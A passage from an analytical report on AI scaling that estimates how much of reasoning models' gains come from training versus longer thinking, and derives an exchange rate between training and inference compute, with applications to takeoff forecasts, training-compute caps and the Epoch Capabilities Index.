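Their figures allow a rough correction. Suppose that the logarithm of the gain rises in a straight line with the logarithm of tokens. Extended thinking multiplies tokens by about 15 and the gain by 3.2, which makes 0.425 orders of magnitude of training compute for each order of magnitude of tokens. At that rate, writing 2.5 times as much is worth a factor of about 1.5. Reasoning training at equal length is then worth about 2.1 rather than 3.2, and

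gain ≈ 2.14 × (tokens relative to Claude 3.5 Sonnet)^0.425.

| Tokens per answer, relative to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Implied compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 |
| 2.5 (Claude 3.7, extended thinking off) | 3.2 |
| 10 | 5.7 |
| 37.5 (Claude 3.7, extended thinking on) | 10 |
| 100 | 15 |

The inputs are rounded central estimates and the last row is an extrapolation, so only the general pattern deserves much trust. The same trained model performs as if it had twice its predecessor's training compute at one answer length and ten times at another. In Ho and Berg's results, versions of 3.7 with larger token budgets also tended to have larger gains.

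The gain also varies with the benchmark. With 64,000 tokens of thinking, the gain for 3.7 was four times as high on Mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond. On about a tenth of the benchmarks for which Epoch AI had suitable pairs of models, the gain was about 1, meaning that reasoning brought essentially no improvement. Reasoning barely helped on GeoBench, in which a model guesses where a photograph was taken. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* finds that even the gain measured for changes to pretraining, which involve no thinking budget, depends strongly on the scale of compute and on the older method chosen for comparison.

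### Ord's case that most of the gain is inference

Ord used the same Epoch AI data and the same assumption about the two Claude models, but corrected for length in benchmark points. He drew a line through Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores against the logarithm of tokens and extended it back to the number of tokens that 3.5 uses. He counted the gap between the line and 3.5's score at that point as the gain from training, and the rise along the line from there to the longest thinking budget as the gain from extra tokens.

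| Benchmark | Points from training, at equal length | Points from longer thinking | Share from longer thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

Ord argues against people who treat reasoning training as a cheap way to make a smarter model. They often point out that a reasoning model beats its base model even with thinking turned off. Ord replies that turning thinking off removes only the separate thinking section. The model still reasons in its visible answer, at greater length than the base model does.

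The last row of the table is a slight overstatement, because a straight line fits poorly near the floor of a benchmark. But Ord finds that training's share is still substantially smaller with any reasonable S-curve.

Epoch AI's *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* reports that each tenfold increase in training compute comes with a gain of about 12 points on GPQA Diamond and 17 on MATH Level 5. At that rate, the 9 points from training on GPQA Diamond correspond to 5.6 times as much training compute, and the 15 points from thinking to 18 times as much. On MATH Level 5, the factors are 2.3 for training and 44 for thinking. On each benchmark, the two factors multiply to about 100, the top of Ho and Berg's range. The totals are this high because Epoch AI's trends, which cover models from many developers, convert the same number of points into more compute than Ho and Berg's curves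 do.

Ord's split is weak because it depends on the order of the two steps. He adds the training first, at the short length, and then the extra tokens. Someone could also first make Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 30 times as much, then add the training. If 3.5 gained nothing from the extra length, training would account for all 34 points on MATH. If it gained as much as 3.7 did, Ord's figures would hold. Nobody has published 3.5's score at that length, so the data are compatible with a training share anywhere from 18 to 100 percent.

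The argument about shares is therefore partly about how to credit the interaction between training and thinking, the points that appear only when a model has both. Ord doesn't deny the interaction, since he writes that reinforcement learning taught the model to make productive use of much longer chains of thought. He is concerned with who pays, and how often. *How Well Does RL Scale?* gives a total training cost about 1.01 times that of the base model and a cost per answer about 30 times as high, so "mostly from inference" fairly describes the costs for a company that has to serve the model. A forecaster who wants to know how reasoning training affects scores at a generous inference budget needs the comparison at that budget, where the contribution could be several times larger than Ord's 4 to 9 points.

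### Whether later gains follow the same pattern

Ord extends the argument to later models by comparing the two panels of OpenAI's original o1 chart. He reads both axes as covering about a hundredfold increase in compute. Over that range, more reinforcement learning raised accuracy from about 33 to 66 percent, and more thinking raised it from about 20 to 80 percent. The training slope is roughly half the thinking slope, so it takes 10,000 times the reinforcement learning to match 100 times the thinking. He finds the same ratio in later releases. By his estimate, o3 had about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, and o1 needs about three times as many tokens as o3 to match its performance.

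That last comparison also counts against a strong reading of his thesis. If o3 matches o1's score with a third of the tokens, training has improved the model at a fixed token budget.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this, including that when a model can solve a task by thinking longer, doing so often takes less compute than more reinforcement learning. But it considers the evidence for the 10,000-fold figure thin, because the slopes come from a handful of points on a chart with unnumbered axes. In smaller experiments, a better training algorithm had more than twice the slope of a standard one. The article adds that reinforcement learning has let models do some tasks that earlier models could not do with any amount of thinking. For such tasks, the compute-equivalent gain in tokens has no finite value, and a percentage split between training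 and thinking doesn't mean much.

It also gives an example in which token use fell. OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens in April 2025 to score about 27 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. GPT-5.2 at low effort needed about 5 million for that score in December. These are different models, so we can't credit the whole ninefold reduction to reinforcement learning, but it clearly did not come from longer thinking.

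Longer tasks provide similar evidence. *AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting less affordable* (2026) caps each model's spending at a fraction of what a person would cost for the same task, so the cap rises for larger tasks, which need more tokens. The time horizon doubled about every three months with no cap, and almost as fast with a cap at one thirty-second of the human cost. The caps were applied afterward to existing runs, not imposed during new ones. Still, this result is hard to reconcile with the idea that most progress since the first reasoning models has come from spending more on each unit of work. Ord's result on the Claude pair seems sound for the step it measures, from a model that answers briefly to one that thinks, but I would not extend it to later generations.

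### Experiments that change training and thinking separately

Outsiders can retrain open models, though not Claude, and control how much those models think. Several studies from 2026 do this, mostly on small models and narrow tasks.

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, tested whether a "no thinking" mode really removes thinking. They gave Qwen3-8B, an open model with both modes, more reinforcement learning with thinking switched off. Its accuracy on 90 AIME problems rose from 17 to 43 percent, while its answers grew from 2,700 to 7,200 tokens and came to include many words such as "wait". With thinking on, the original model scored 74 percent using about 17,000 tokens. A straight line between the original model's accuracy in the two modes, with tokens on a logarithmic axis, gives about 47 percent at 7,200 tokens, so the extra length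 is enough to account for the whole improvement.

Zhu and colleagues also identified a small part of the model's internal activity that differs between the two modes. Resetting it to the original model's values removed 75 percent of the gain. This supports Ord's objection to the "no thinking" comparison, though it doesn't prove that Claude 3.7 Sonnet works the same way.

Training can still help when length stays the same. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, trained a 36-billion-parameter model on competitive programming. Within a single run, accuracy rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the average number of tokens. Training and thinking increased together, so one run can't separate their effects. But a second run began with practice at judging whether a given solution was correct. At roughly 70,000 tokens, it reached about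 38 percent accuracy, compared with 33 percent for the run without that practice, so the 5-point gain came from training. In another variant, randomising the token limit during training made the line steeper, so each tenfold increase in tokens added more accuracy.

*Beyond What Seems Necessary* (2026) varied how long a model could reason during training on mathematics, then tested every version with a limit of 4,096 tokens. Versions with longer training limits did steadily better on unfamiliar kinds of problems. On familiar kinds, training limits above 256 tokens brought no clear improvement. This favours training as the explanation, but versions tested with the same limit can still use different numbers of tokens. Under the largest training limit, the model's answers kept getting longer as training went on, which may account for some of the benefit.

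*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) comes closest to the missing measurement on Claude 3.5. It compares versions of the open model Olmo-3 from successive stages of post-training on multi-digit addition problems. The final version, after reinforcement learning, kept benefiting from extra tokens for longer than the earlier ones. The researchers then had each version answer using the others' chains of thought. All three did about equally well with any given chain, and chains from the final version helped all of them.

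On this task, the earlier versions could use good reasoning but were worse at producing it. This fits both the view that training makes long thinking useful and Ord's view that the benefit comes through the tokens. The finding may not carry over to hard mathematics, because addition is a simple task and the final version's chain of thought raised its own accuracy by only 6.2 percentage points.

Parallel attempts give slightly different results. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) compared Qwen3-4B with a version that had received further reinforcement learning, allowing up to 128 attempts per question. More attempts narrowed the gap, but it closed only with attempts at different temperatures as well. Temperature controls how random the model's choices are. The measure counts a question as solved if any attempt is right, which assumes a perfect rule for picking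 the answer.

### What a fit without budgets makes of o1

In a dataset that records training compute, date and capability, o1 has nearly the same compute as GPT-4o but a much higher score. The difference is 0.51 on the scale of Ho and colleagues. If o1 took 20 percent more training compute than GPT-4o, the extra compute accounts for 0.168 × ln(1.2), or 0.03, of that difference. The remaining 0.48 has to go into the fit's intercept as algorithmic progress, where it is equivalent to multiplying training compute by about 17 in a single step.

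The split determines how much of the gain would remain at GPT-4o's answer length. No one has measured the split for o1, so the figures below use the estimates for Claude, applied to the logarithm of the gain.

| Assumed share from longer thinking | Algorithmic progress left at equal length |
|---|---|
| None (the budget is missing from the fit) | 17-fold |
| 50% (Ho and Berg) | 4.2-fold |
| 63% (Ord, GPQA Diamond) | 2.9-fold |
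| 92% (Ord, Mock AIME) | 1.3-fold |

The faster rise in the best capability scores after April 2024 can be converted into training compute in the same way. Ho and colleagues estimate that these scores rose by 0.352 a year before that date and 0.689 a year after it. If training compute grew at the same pace in both periods, the extra 0.337 a year looks like a further 7.4-fold annual fall in the compute needed for a given capability, whether it comes from better methods or longer thinking.

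Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted separate trends to reasoning and non-reasoning models. On three of four measures, reasoning models showed a one-off jump followed by progress two to three times as fast. A single rise in token budgets could explain the jump, but the faster trend would need budgets that keep rising, or better training. The report's analysis can't separate these explanations, because larger inference budgets, heavier reinforcement learning and reasoning tokens all arrived within a few months. The fourth measure showed no acceleration. It comes from WeirdML, a coding benchmark that allows five submissions and no outside tools. This result would be expected if larger budgets drove the speed-up, but WeirdML doesn't hold the length of thinking constant, and it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

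Adding a yes-or-no column for "reasoning model" would not correct the fit. *Inference Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025) found that token use varies widely even among models with similar accuracy, so the label is a poor substitute for a token count. Missing budgets also don't explain every high estimate of algorithmic progress. One critic of *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* attributes its result mainly to Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, two models that used unusually large amounts of training compute for their capabilities. Later models could match them with less training compute, whatever their token budgets.

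According to the table's other rows, a developer would now need between about a quarter and four-fifths of GPT-4o's training compute to match it with a model that answers as briefly. A forecaster relying on the 17-fold figure could mistakenly expect a seventeenth to be enough.

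## The exchange rate between training compute and inference compute

A forecaster with figures for both kinds of compute can fit them together and ask how much of one replaces the other. In the equation capability = a + b · log(training) + c · log(inference), a tenfold cut in training compute lowers capability by b points, and a tenfold increase in inference compute raises it by c points. Making up for the cut therefore takes

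r = b / c

orders of magnitude of extra inference compute. This ratio is the exchange rate between the two. On a chart with both kinds of compute on logarithmic axes, models of equal capability lie along a line that falls by r for each order of magnitude of training compute. Such a line is an equal-capability curve.

The exchange rate is in one way easier to measure than b or c, because it doesn't depend on the capability scale. Two models that tie in percentage points on a benchmark also tie in log-odds, so a researcher can look for ties without transforming the scores to make an S-curve linear. But the rate depends on the unit of inference. A model with less training compute is usually smaller and performs fewer operations per token, so r is lower when inference is measured in FLOP than when it is measured in tokens.

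### Hex

The cleanest measurement of r comes from Hex, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a rhombus of hexagonal cells, each trying to connect two opposite sides. Jones (2021) trained neural networks of various sizes on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 with AlphaZero, a method in which a program improves by playing against itself. To choose each move, the program runs a tree search, which explores possible continuations and uses the network to judge the resulting positions. The number of positions explored, called nodes, sets the program's inference compute, and an experimenter can change that number without retraining the network.

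Jones first kept the search at 64 nodes and varied the training compute. With little training compute, the programs played no better than chance. Above some threshold, their Elo rating (the scale chess players use) rose in a straight line with the logarithm of compute until it levelled off at perfect play. On the rising part, ten times the compute added about 500 Elo points, so a program with twice its opponent's compute won roughly two games in three. Each step up in board size multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by about seven. Jones mainly wanted to show that experiments on small boards can predict the results of experiments on large boards, which take far more compute.

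Jones then varied the size of the search at test time on the 9×9 board. For the same playing strength, a program with ten times the training compute needed only about a fifteenth of the test-time compute. Fifteen is 1.18 orders of magnitude, so the lines of equal strength have the form

log(inference) = constant − 1.18 · log(training),

with a larger constant for stronger play. They end where the search has shrunk to a single node, because there is no search left to cut.

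This design avoids most of the problems that affect data on language models. Jones trained all the programs with one method and counted the compute directly, so neither release dates nor guesses about training runs can distort the slope. He also measured inference in operations, which includes the extra compute a larger network uses per node. It is unclear whether the number applies to anything besides board games. A Hex program has the exact rules and can simulate any line of play without error, while a language model that reasons for longer has to rely on its own judgment of each step.

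### Curves shaped like an L

In a 2023 study for Epoch AI, Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson collected similar evidence for five techniques, including Jones's tree search. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* reproduces their table, which gives, in orders of magnitude (OOM), the largest trade each technique allows. Dividing the inference column by the training column gives the average exchange rate over the whole range.

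| Technique | Training compute (OOM) | Inference compute (OOM) | Average r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a smaller model on more text | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Tree search | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Pruning (removing weights after training) | about 1 | about 1 | about 1 |
| Repeated sampling, answers expensive to check | 1 | 1.45 | 1.45 |
| Repeated sampling, answers cheap to check | 3 | 6 | 2.0 |
| Chain of thought | not available | not available | not available |

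Villalobos and Atkinson inferred from these figures that, as a rule of thumb, each technique saves about one order of magnitude of one kind of compute but requires somewhat more than one extra order of magnitude of the other. The exception is work such as writing a program that must pass automatic tests. A model that makes a million times as many attempts at such a task can match a model with a thousand times the training compute, because the tests show which attempt succeeded.

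The ranges in the table matter as much as the rates. Past the end of a range, extra inference compute adds almost nothing, so it can't make up for a further cut in training, and the equal-capability curve turns nearly vertical. At the other end, the model already uses the least inference compute it can, so further training can't reduce it and the curve turns flat. The curve is therefore roughly L-shaped. Villalobos and Atkinson thought that a developer could reduce training compute by at most two or three orders of magnitude by combining techniques, because techniques that work in similar ways interfere with each other.

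The interaction term h · x · z, for stronger models that gain more per token, bends the curves in the same direction. With x and z again the logarithms of training compute and tokens above their starting values, the exchange rate is

r = (b + h · z) / (c + h · x).

With the invented values b = 10, c = 4 and h = 2, r is 2.5 at the starting point. If a developer keeps the same training compute but uses 100 times as many tokens, r rises to 3.5, so it takes more inference to make up for each further cut in training. Any single published value of r therefore applies only to a limited range of training and inference compute.

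The empty last row is a serious gap today. In 2023 developers either used chain of thought or didn't, so Villalobos and Atkinson had no way to vary the amount. The reasoning models of late 2024 made that row the most important one, so the rest of the table is a weak guide to current systems.

The exchange rate also determines how a developer should divide its compute between training and inference. Suppose it uses 1 unit for training and 100 for inference over the model's lifetime. At a rate of one to one, it could train with 10 units and serve answers of the same quality with 10, for a total of 20 instead of 101. Epoch AI shows that the total is lowest when training compute equals r times inference compute. Training's share is then r / (1 + r), which is half at r = 1 and two-thirds at r = 2, so plausible rates all imply that training and inference compute should be similar in size. This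 result concerns total inference across all users. A developer can reach the balance by serving more people as well as by letting the model think for longer, so a forecaster can't use the result to predict how tokens per task will grow.

### How many AI workers a stock of chips can run

Forecasts of takeoff use the exchange rate for a different purpose. Davidson's 2023 model of takeoff speeds, published by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, estimates when AI will be able to do essentially all cognitive work. His best guess was that training such a system with 2020 algorithms would take 10³⁶ FLOP, and running one copy 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. By the time anyone could afford the training run, the world would have enough chips to run about 10 trillion copies. That is far more workers than AI research could use, so a developer could train a weaker model earlier and use the surplus chips to let it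 think for longer.

Davidson estimated that this would cut the necessary training run by one to three orders of magnitude, possibly more, and bring forward his best-guess date for full automation by about five years. The drawback is a smaller workforce. In his example, a developer trains a model with 10³⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of the requirement, and has enough chips to run 100 billion copies of the full system. He supposes that the weaker model does as much work on those chips as 1 billion full copies would. Matching the work of one full copy then takes 100 times as much inference compute, in return for a 100-fold cut in training compute, which is an exchange rate of 1.

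The rate applies twice over a hundredfold cut in training, so small differences in r have large effects:

| Exchange rate r | Extra compute per worker | Workers on the same chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Davidson's example) | 100-fold | 1 billion |
| 1.18 (Jones, Hex) | 230-fold | 440 million |
| 1.4 | 630-fold | 160 million |
| 2 | 10,000-fold | 10 million |

The last row isn't an extreme case, since elsewhere in the same report Davidson illustrates the trade with a training run 10 times too small and 100 times the thinking time, a rate of 2. His two illustrations differ by a factor of 100 in the number of workers. Even 10 million workers would be a huge research staff compared with the tens of thousands of people he counted as working on the software of leading AI systems, so his conclusion that automation could come earlier holds at either rate. A forecast of how fast the research would then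 go depends more on the rate.

The calculation also assumes that the trade holds over two orders of magnitude, which is more than most techniques in the 2023 table allow. Davidson capped the trade for this reason, and listed the cap seventh among the parameters that matter most for takeoff speed. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many: AI and increasing returns* uses the same trade in an economic model and also limits it to a few orders of magnitude.

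That model shows why economists care about the rate. Suppose a developer spends 10²⁶ FLOP on training and the same on inference. If it doubles the inference compute, it can run twice as many copies of the AI and get twice the output. If the exchange rate is one to one, doubling the training compute instead also doubles the output, because each piece of work then needs half as much inference compute. Doubling both gives four times the output for twice the compute.

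### An estimate from public benchmark scores

By 2026, there were enough public results on reasoning models to attempt the same measurement on language models. Ruiloba Portilla took scores and output token counts from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs many models through the same benchmarks, and matched them with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. The main analysis covers GPQA Diamond, AIME 2025, a long-context reasoning test, and Humanity's Last Exam, a large set of expert-level questions.

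Ruiloba Portilla sorted the runs into bands of training compute, each half an order of magnitude wide, and into eight bands of token use, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, then averaged the ten highest scores in each combination of bands. Joining these averages across the token bands gives one curve for each level of training compute. The horizontal distance between two curves at the same score is the exchange rate in tokens.

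On all four benchmarks, the bands with more training compute generally have higher curves. To measure the gap, Ruiloba Portilla drew a horizontal line at 70 percent on GPQA Diamond. The curve for models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP crosses it at 111,300 tokens, and the curve for 10²⁴ FLOP at 1.6 million. The article's headline result is that reducing training compute by one order of magnitude requires about 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference compute, or 25 times as much.

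Dividing 1.6 million tokens by 111,300 gives 14.4, which is 1.16 orders of magnitude, not 1.4. The appendix names this comparison as the source of the 1.4, so either that figure or one of the token counts is wrong. A second comparison in the article, on the long-context test, is closer to 1.16. Models trained with 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP needed about one order of magnitude more tokens to match those trained with 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP.

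### From tokens to operations

Even the corrected figure counts tokens, whereas the headline is about inference compute. Ruiloba Portilla acknowledges that tokens are an imprecise stand-in for it, but doesn't convert them. A model with N active parameters performs about 2N operations per token, so the conversion depends on how much smaller the model with less training is. If N grows as the m-th power of training compute, then

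r in FLOP = r in tokens − m.

The usual assumption that m is 0.5 comes from the Chinchilla scaling law, which DeepMind researchers published in 2022. Under this law, parameters and training tokens should increase at the same rate, so both grow as the square root of training compute. A model with a tenth of the training compute then has about a third of the parameters (1 / √10) and uses about a third of the compute per token. It generates 14.4 times as many tokens, so its total inference compute is about 4.5 times as high.

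Other assumptions give quite different answers:

| If training compute falls tenfold, parameters fall by a factor of | Extra inference compute | r in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (same size, less training data) | 14-fold | 1.16 |
| 1.4 (as between the two gpt-oss models) | 10-fold | 1.0 |
| 3.2 (Chinchilla) | 4.5-fold | 0.66 |
| 5.4 (the 0.73 power of Kaplan and colleagues) | 2.7-fold | 0.43 |

The second row uses active parameters, of which the larger gpt-oss model has 5.1 billion and the smaller one 3.6 billion. Most of the ninefold difference in training compute therefore came from using more training data. Developers who build models this way save much less inference compute per token than the Chinchilla rule implies. I think 4.5-fold is a reasonable middle value, but anything from 3-fold to 14-fold is possible.

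Ruiloba Portilla supports the 1.4 figure by describing it as in line with the one to two orders of magnitude that Villalobos and Atkinson estimated, but their range refers to compute. Converting 1.4 to compute under the Chinchilla assumption gives 0.66, which is below that range. In Davidson's example, a rate of 0.66 would leave about 5 billion workers instead of 1 billion.

Whether to express the exchange rate in tokens or FLOP depends on its use. A forecaster who regresses scores on training compute and tokens needs the rate in tokens, because the coefficient on training compute already accounts for the compute used per token. Someone who wants to know how many copies a data centre can run, or how much inference compute a developer would need to get around a limit on training, needs the rate in FLOP.

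Ruiloba Portilla wrote the analysis to test limits on training compute. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord had estimated that ten times the inference compute is worth between half and one order of magnitude of pretraining compute. He suggested 0.7 as a rule of thumb, which means that each order of magnitude of training compute trades for about 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference compute. At this exchange rate, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP needs about 19,000 times the inference compute to perform like one trained with 10²⁷. At the corrected rate of 0.66, it needs about 95 times. The correction therefore makes a cap on training compute look easier to get around than Ord's article suggests, if the exchange rate holds over three orders of magnitude.

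Ruiloba Portilla argues that inference compute can't substitute for training compute indefinitely, since scores on every benchmark level off beyond some number of tokens. But as the article notes, the data come from single runs and leave out repeated sampling with a filter. In the 2023 table, the tradeoff extends furthest for repeated sampling when answers are easy to check.

### How far to trust the number

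The averages cover only the best models in each bin, so a bin with more models tends to have a higher average. Suppose the scores in two bins have the same mean and a standard deviation of 10 points, but one bin has ten models and the other has a hundred. The top ten in the smaller bin will average the same as the whole bin, while the top ten in the larger bin will average about 17 points more. Public results are spread unevenly over training compute and token use, so differences in the number of runs per bin may account for some of the distance between the curves.

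The points on one curve also come from different models. The score at 100,000 tokens may come from a model that answers briefly, and the score at a million from another with heavy reasoning training. Each model's token count depended on its training and effort setting rather than on a fixed budget, and a weak model may write a lot because it is stuck. Some of the levelling off at high token counts could reflect this, so the levelling off is weaker evidence for a limit than a plateau in one model's own curve would be. Controlled sweeps, in which an evaluator runs the same models over a range of budgets, avoid this problem.

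Release dates create a larger error, because the bins for training compute mix models from different periods and newer models use better methods. Ho and colleagues estimated that better methods are equivalent to a sixfold increase in training compute each year, or 0.78 orders of magnitude. If the models in the larger-compute bin are on average six months newer, their real advantage is about 1.39 orders of magnitude rather than 1, and r in tokens falls from 1.16 to 0.83. If they are six months older, the advantage is 0.61 orders of magnitude and r rises to 1.9. The second case may be more likely, since a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP needs recent methods to reach 70 percent on GPQA Diamond.

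The training compute figures are also uncertain. Most developers of closed models don't disclose them, and an estimate that is off by a factor of three moves a model by one band. Grouping models into bands adds further error. If two bands start one order of magnitude apart and each is half an order wide, the training compute of models in the two bands can differ by 0.5 to 1.5 orders, which gives a rate between 0.8 and 2.3. The headline figure is also based on only one score on one benchmark.

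Ruiloba Portilla's comparison of the two gpt-oss models avoids several of these problems, because OpenAI released them together and described how it built them. The chart's caption describes three effort settings for each model, but according to the appendix, the calculation uses only low and high effort, which gives four scores per benchmark. For each model, c is the gain in score from low to high effort divided by the increase in the logarithm of tokens. Dividing the gap between the two models' scores at the same effort by the logarithm of 9 gives an estimate of b.

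These numbers could yield an exchange rate for every benchmark, with date and recipe nearly constant. The article instead reports how c differs between the models, finding that the larger one tends to gain more per token on the harder benchmarks. The estimate of b would need one adjustment, because two models at "high" effort don't necessarily write the same number of tokens. Two points per model are also too few to show where either curve bends. I'd still put more weight on a rate from such pairs than on one from the bins.

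A third estimate comes from the earlier comparison of the Claude models, where each order of magnitude of tokens was equivalent to about 0.425 orders of magnitude of training compute. That implies r of about 2.4 in tokens, twice the figure from the bins. Both estimates come from few models, and these errors could produce a difference of about this size.

### Choosing a model's size for the way people will use it

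All these estimates take trained models as given. A developer who knows in advance that a model will make many attempts at each problem can train a different one. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, worked out which one, with a scaling law that covers training and repeated sampling together. It starts from the Chinchilla law and adds a term for the number of attempts k:

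loss = E + A / Nᵘ + B / Dᵛ + G / kʷ.

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The exponents and the other capital letters are positive constants that the researchers fitted to data. The loss here is the negative logarithm of the chance that at least one of k attempts is right, averaged over questions. With one attempt, the last term is constant and the formula reduces to the Chinchilla law.

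The developer has two budgets. Training uses 6 · N · D operations, and k attempts use 2 · N · k operations per token. With both budgets fixed, a larger model gets less training data and fewer attempts. Minimising the loss over N gives the condition

u · A / Nᵘ = v · B / Dᵛ + w · G / kʷ.

The left side is the benefit of a slightly larger model. The right side is the harm from having less training data and fewer attempts. Chinchilla includes only the data term. Adding the attempts term makes the best model smaller, which frees training compute for more data.

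Roberts and colleagues used a budget of 140 billion operations per token for their forecasts, which is enough for one attempt by a model with 70 billion parameters. The same compute allows ten attempts by a model with 7 billion parameters, or about 78 by one with 900 million. Whether ten attempts by a weaker model beat one by a stronger model depends on how the success rate varies from question to question.

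For that reason, Roberts and colleagues also fitted a second law that predicts accuracy directly. It models the whole spread of success rates across questions with a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. Calculating the chance of at least one success from the average rate alone would overstate the benefit of sampling. For example, a hypothetical model might never solve half the questions and solve the other half on 40 percent of attempts. Its average success rate is 20 percent, which would imply an 89 percent chance of at least one success in ten attempts, but the true figure cannot exceed 50 percent.

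Roberts and colleagues fitted both laws to 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters, tested on eight simple tasks. When sampling was planned for, both laws favored much smaller models trained on far more text than the 20 tokens per parameter that practitioners take from Chinchilla. The team then trained such models from scratch, and they outperformed Chinchilla-sized models at the same inference budgets. The advantage persisted after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from worked examples.

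It is uncertain whether the result holds for the largest current models. The forecasts go up to 10²⁵ FLOP, but the test models all had fewer than a billion parameters, and most of the tasks were short completions. The measure also assumes a perfect checker, and without one the best model is larger. The law doesn't cover long chains of thought, which are a different procedure.

Developers have been moving toward smaller models for a given training compute, probably to make serving cheaper. Ruiloba Portilla finds that models' active parameters, relative to the Chinchilla recommendation for their training compute, have shrunk by about 42 percent a year. This complicates every fit to training compute. Two developers could each use 10²⁵ FLOP, one to train a large model meant to answer once and the other to train a small model meant to try a hundred times. The large model would win a test with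 one attempt per question, but the small one might win at equal inference compute with a good checker. Because their training compute is identical, the gap would appear in the fit as noise or a difference in method, when it comes from the inference budgets the developers planned for.

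## The Epoch Capabilities Index: one number per model, taken at its best setting

Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from dozens of benchmarks into one number for each model. Forecasters can use it to fit capability to training compute without collecting benchmark scores themselves. The inference budgets behind those results affect any fit that uses the index, so the fit depends on which score Epoch AI keeps when a model has several.

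### From many benchmarks to one number

The index uses the statistical model of Ho and colleagues. A model's expected score on a benchmark is

score = σ(α · (C − D)), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. The function σ is the S-curve, which turns any number into a share between 0 and 100 percent. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50 percent. A large α means the tasks are about equally hard, so scores climb from near zero to near 100 percent over a narrow range of capability.

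Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1. A model with a capability of 130 should score 27 percent, one at 140 should score 50, and one at 150 should score 73. Between capabilities of 160 and 170, the expected score rises only from 88 to 95 percent, so separating models in that range takes harder benchmarks.

None of the three quantities is known in advance. Ho and colleagues set every capability and difficulty to 0 and every slope to 1, then had a computer adjust them until the predicted scores were as close as possible to the actual ones. This works only if the benchmarks have enough models in common. The calculation doesn't use release dates or training compute, so a forecaster can later compare the result with either one without circular reasoning.

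The scores determine only differences in capability, so the zero point and the unit are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. On the original scale of Ho and colleagues, these models are at 1.81 and 2.65, so one unit on that scale is about 24 index points. With the slope Ho and colleagues report, ten times the training compute adds about 9 index points.

The current index covers 59 benchmarks and 264 models, each with at least four scores. Before fitting, Epoch AI rescales scores so that random guessing counts as zero, and corrects for known faulty questions. In *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, Barry describes a newer fitting method that gives better-founded error bars.

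One number can't describe a model completely. Among benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the S-curve explained 71 percent of the variance on average. Ho and colleagues found that several Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, and worse on GeoBench. They took this as weak evidence that developers specialise. A larger token budget on the software tasks would produce the same pattern, and the fit can't distinguish the two explanations.

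### The highest score at any setting

For each benchmark, Epoch AI keeps a model's highest score from all its runs, whatever the thinking effort or hosting company, to capture the upper end of the model's capabilities. Epoch AI pools runs only when the models have the same name and release date, so the May, August and November 2024 versions of GPT-4o remain separate entries.

The rule seems to date from 2026. In December 2025, Ho and colleagues still listed capabilities for particular settings. An Epoch AI table whose newest models are also from December 2025 lists GPT-5.2 at "xhigh" effort. The documentation for the 264-model index describes the pooling but doesn't include the date it replaced separate scoring.

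An invented model shows what pooling does. It has three effort settings and four benchmark scores at each:

| Benchmark (difficulty) | Low: 2,000 tokens | Medium: 10,000 tokens | High: 50,000 tokens | Score kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (130) | 70% | 78% | 80% | 80% |
| Visual puzzles (138) | 62% | 60% | 57% | 62% |
| Coding with a time limit (142) | 40% | 52% | 49% | 52% |
| Hard mathematics (145) | 20% | 35% | 50% | 50% |
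| Implied capability | 137.6 | 141.6 | 142.8 | 143.6 |

All four benchmarks have a slope of 0.1, so each score implies a capability of D + 10 · logit(score). The last row averages these values, which is simpler than the real fit. The pooled number, 143.6, is 0.8 points above the best single setting because it combines the mathematics score at 50,000 tokens with the coding score at 10,000 and the puzzle score at 2,000. A forecaster who wanted to add a column for inference compute wouldn't know which token count to enter.

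The number also depends on which runs somebody paid for. Without the high-effort runs, the same model would get 141.8.

Random variation also favors models with many settings. If the effort setting makes no difference on some benchmark, but repeated runs vary with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the highest of five runs will on average be 3.5 points too high. In the middle of the S-curve, with a slope of 0.1, that raises the model's score by about 1.4 index points. Adding benchmarks doesn't remove this bias, because the maximum on each one is also too high. GPT-4o had no effort setting, while recent models have several, so the bias mainly favors newer models and slightly exaggerates progress.

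Pooling is reasonable for its stated purpose. Someone who wants to know whether a model can find a dangerous software flaw cares about its best performance, and a fixed low setting would underrate models that developers trained to think at length. But models don't all get the same large budget, because many of the 59 benchmarks are external leaderboards whose operators choose their own limits and settings. The index therefore reports each model's best result among the budgets that happened to be tried.

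### How budgets enter the sixfold estimate

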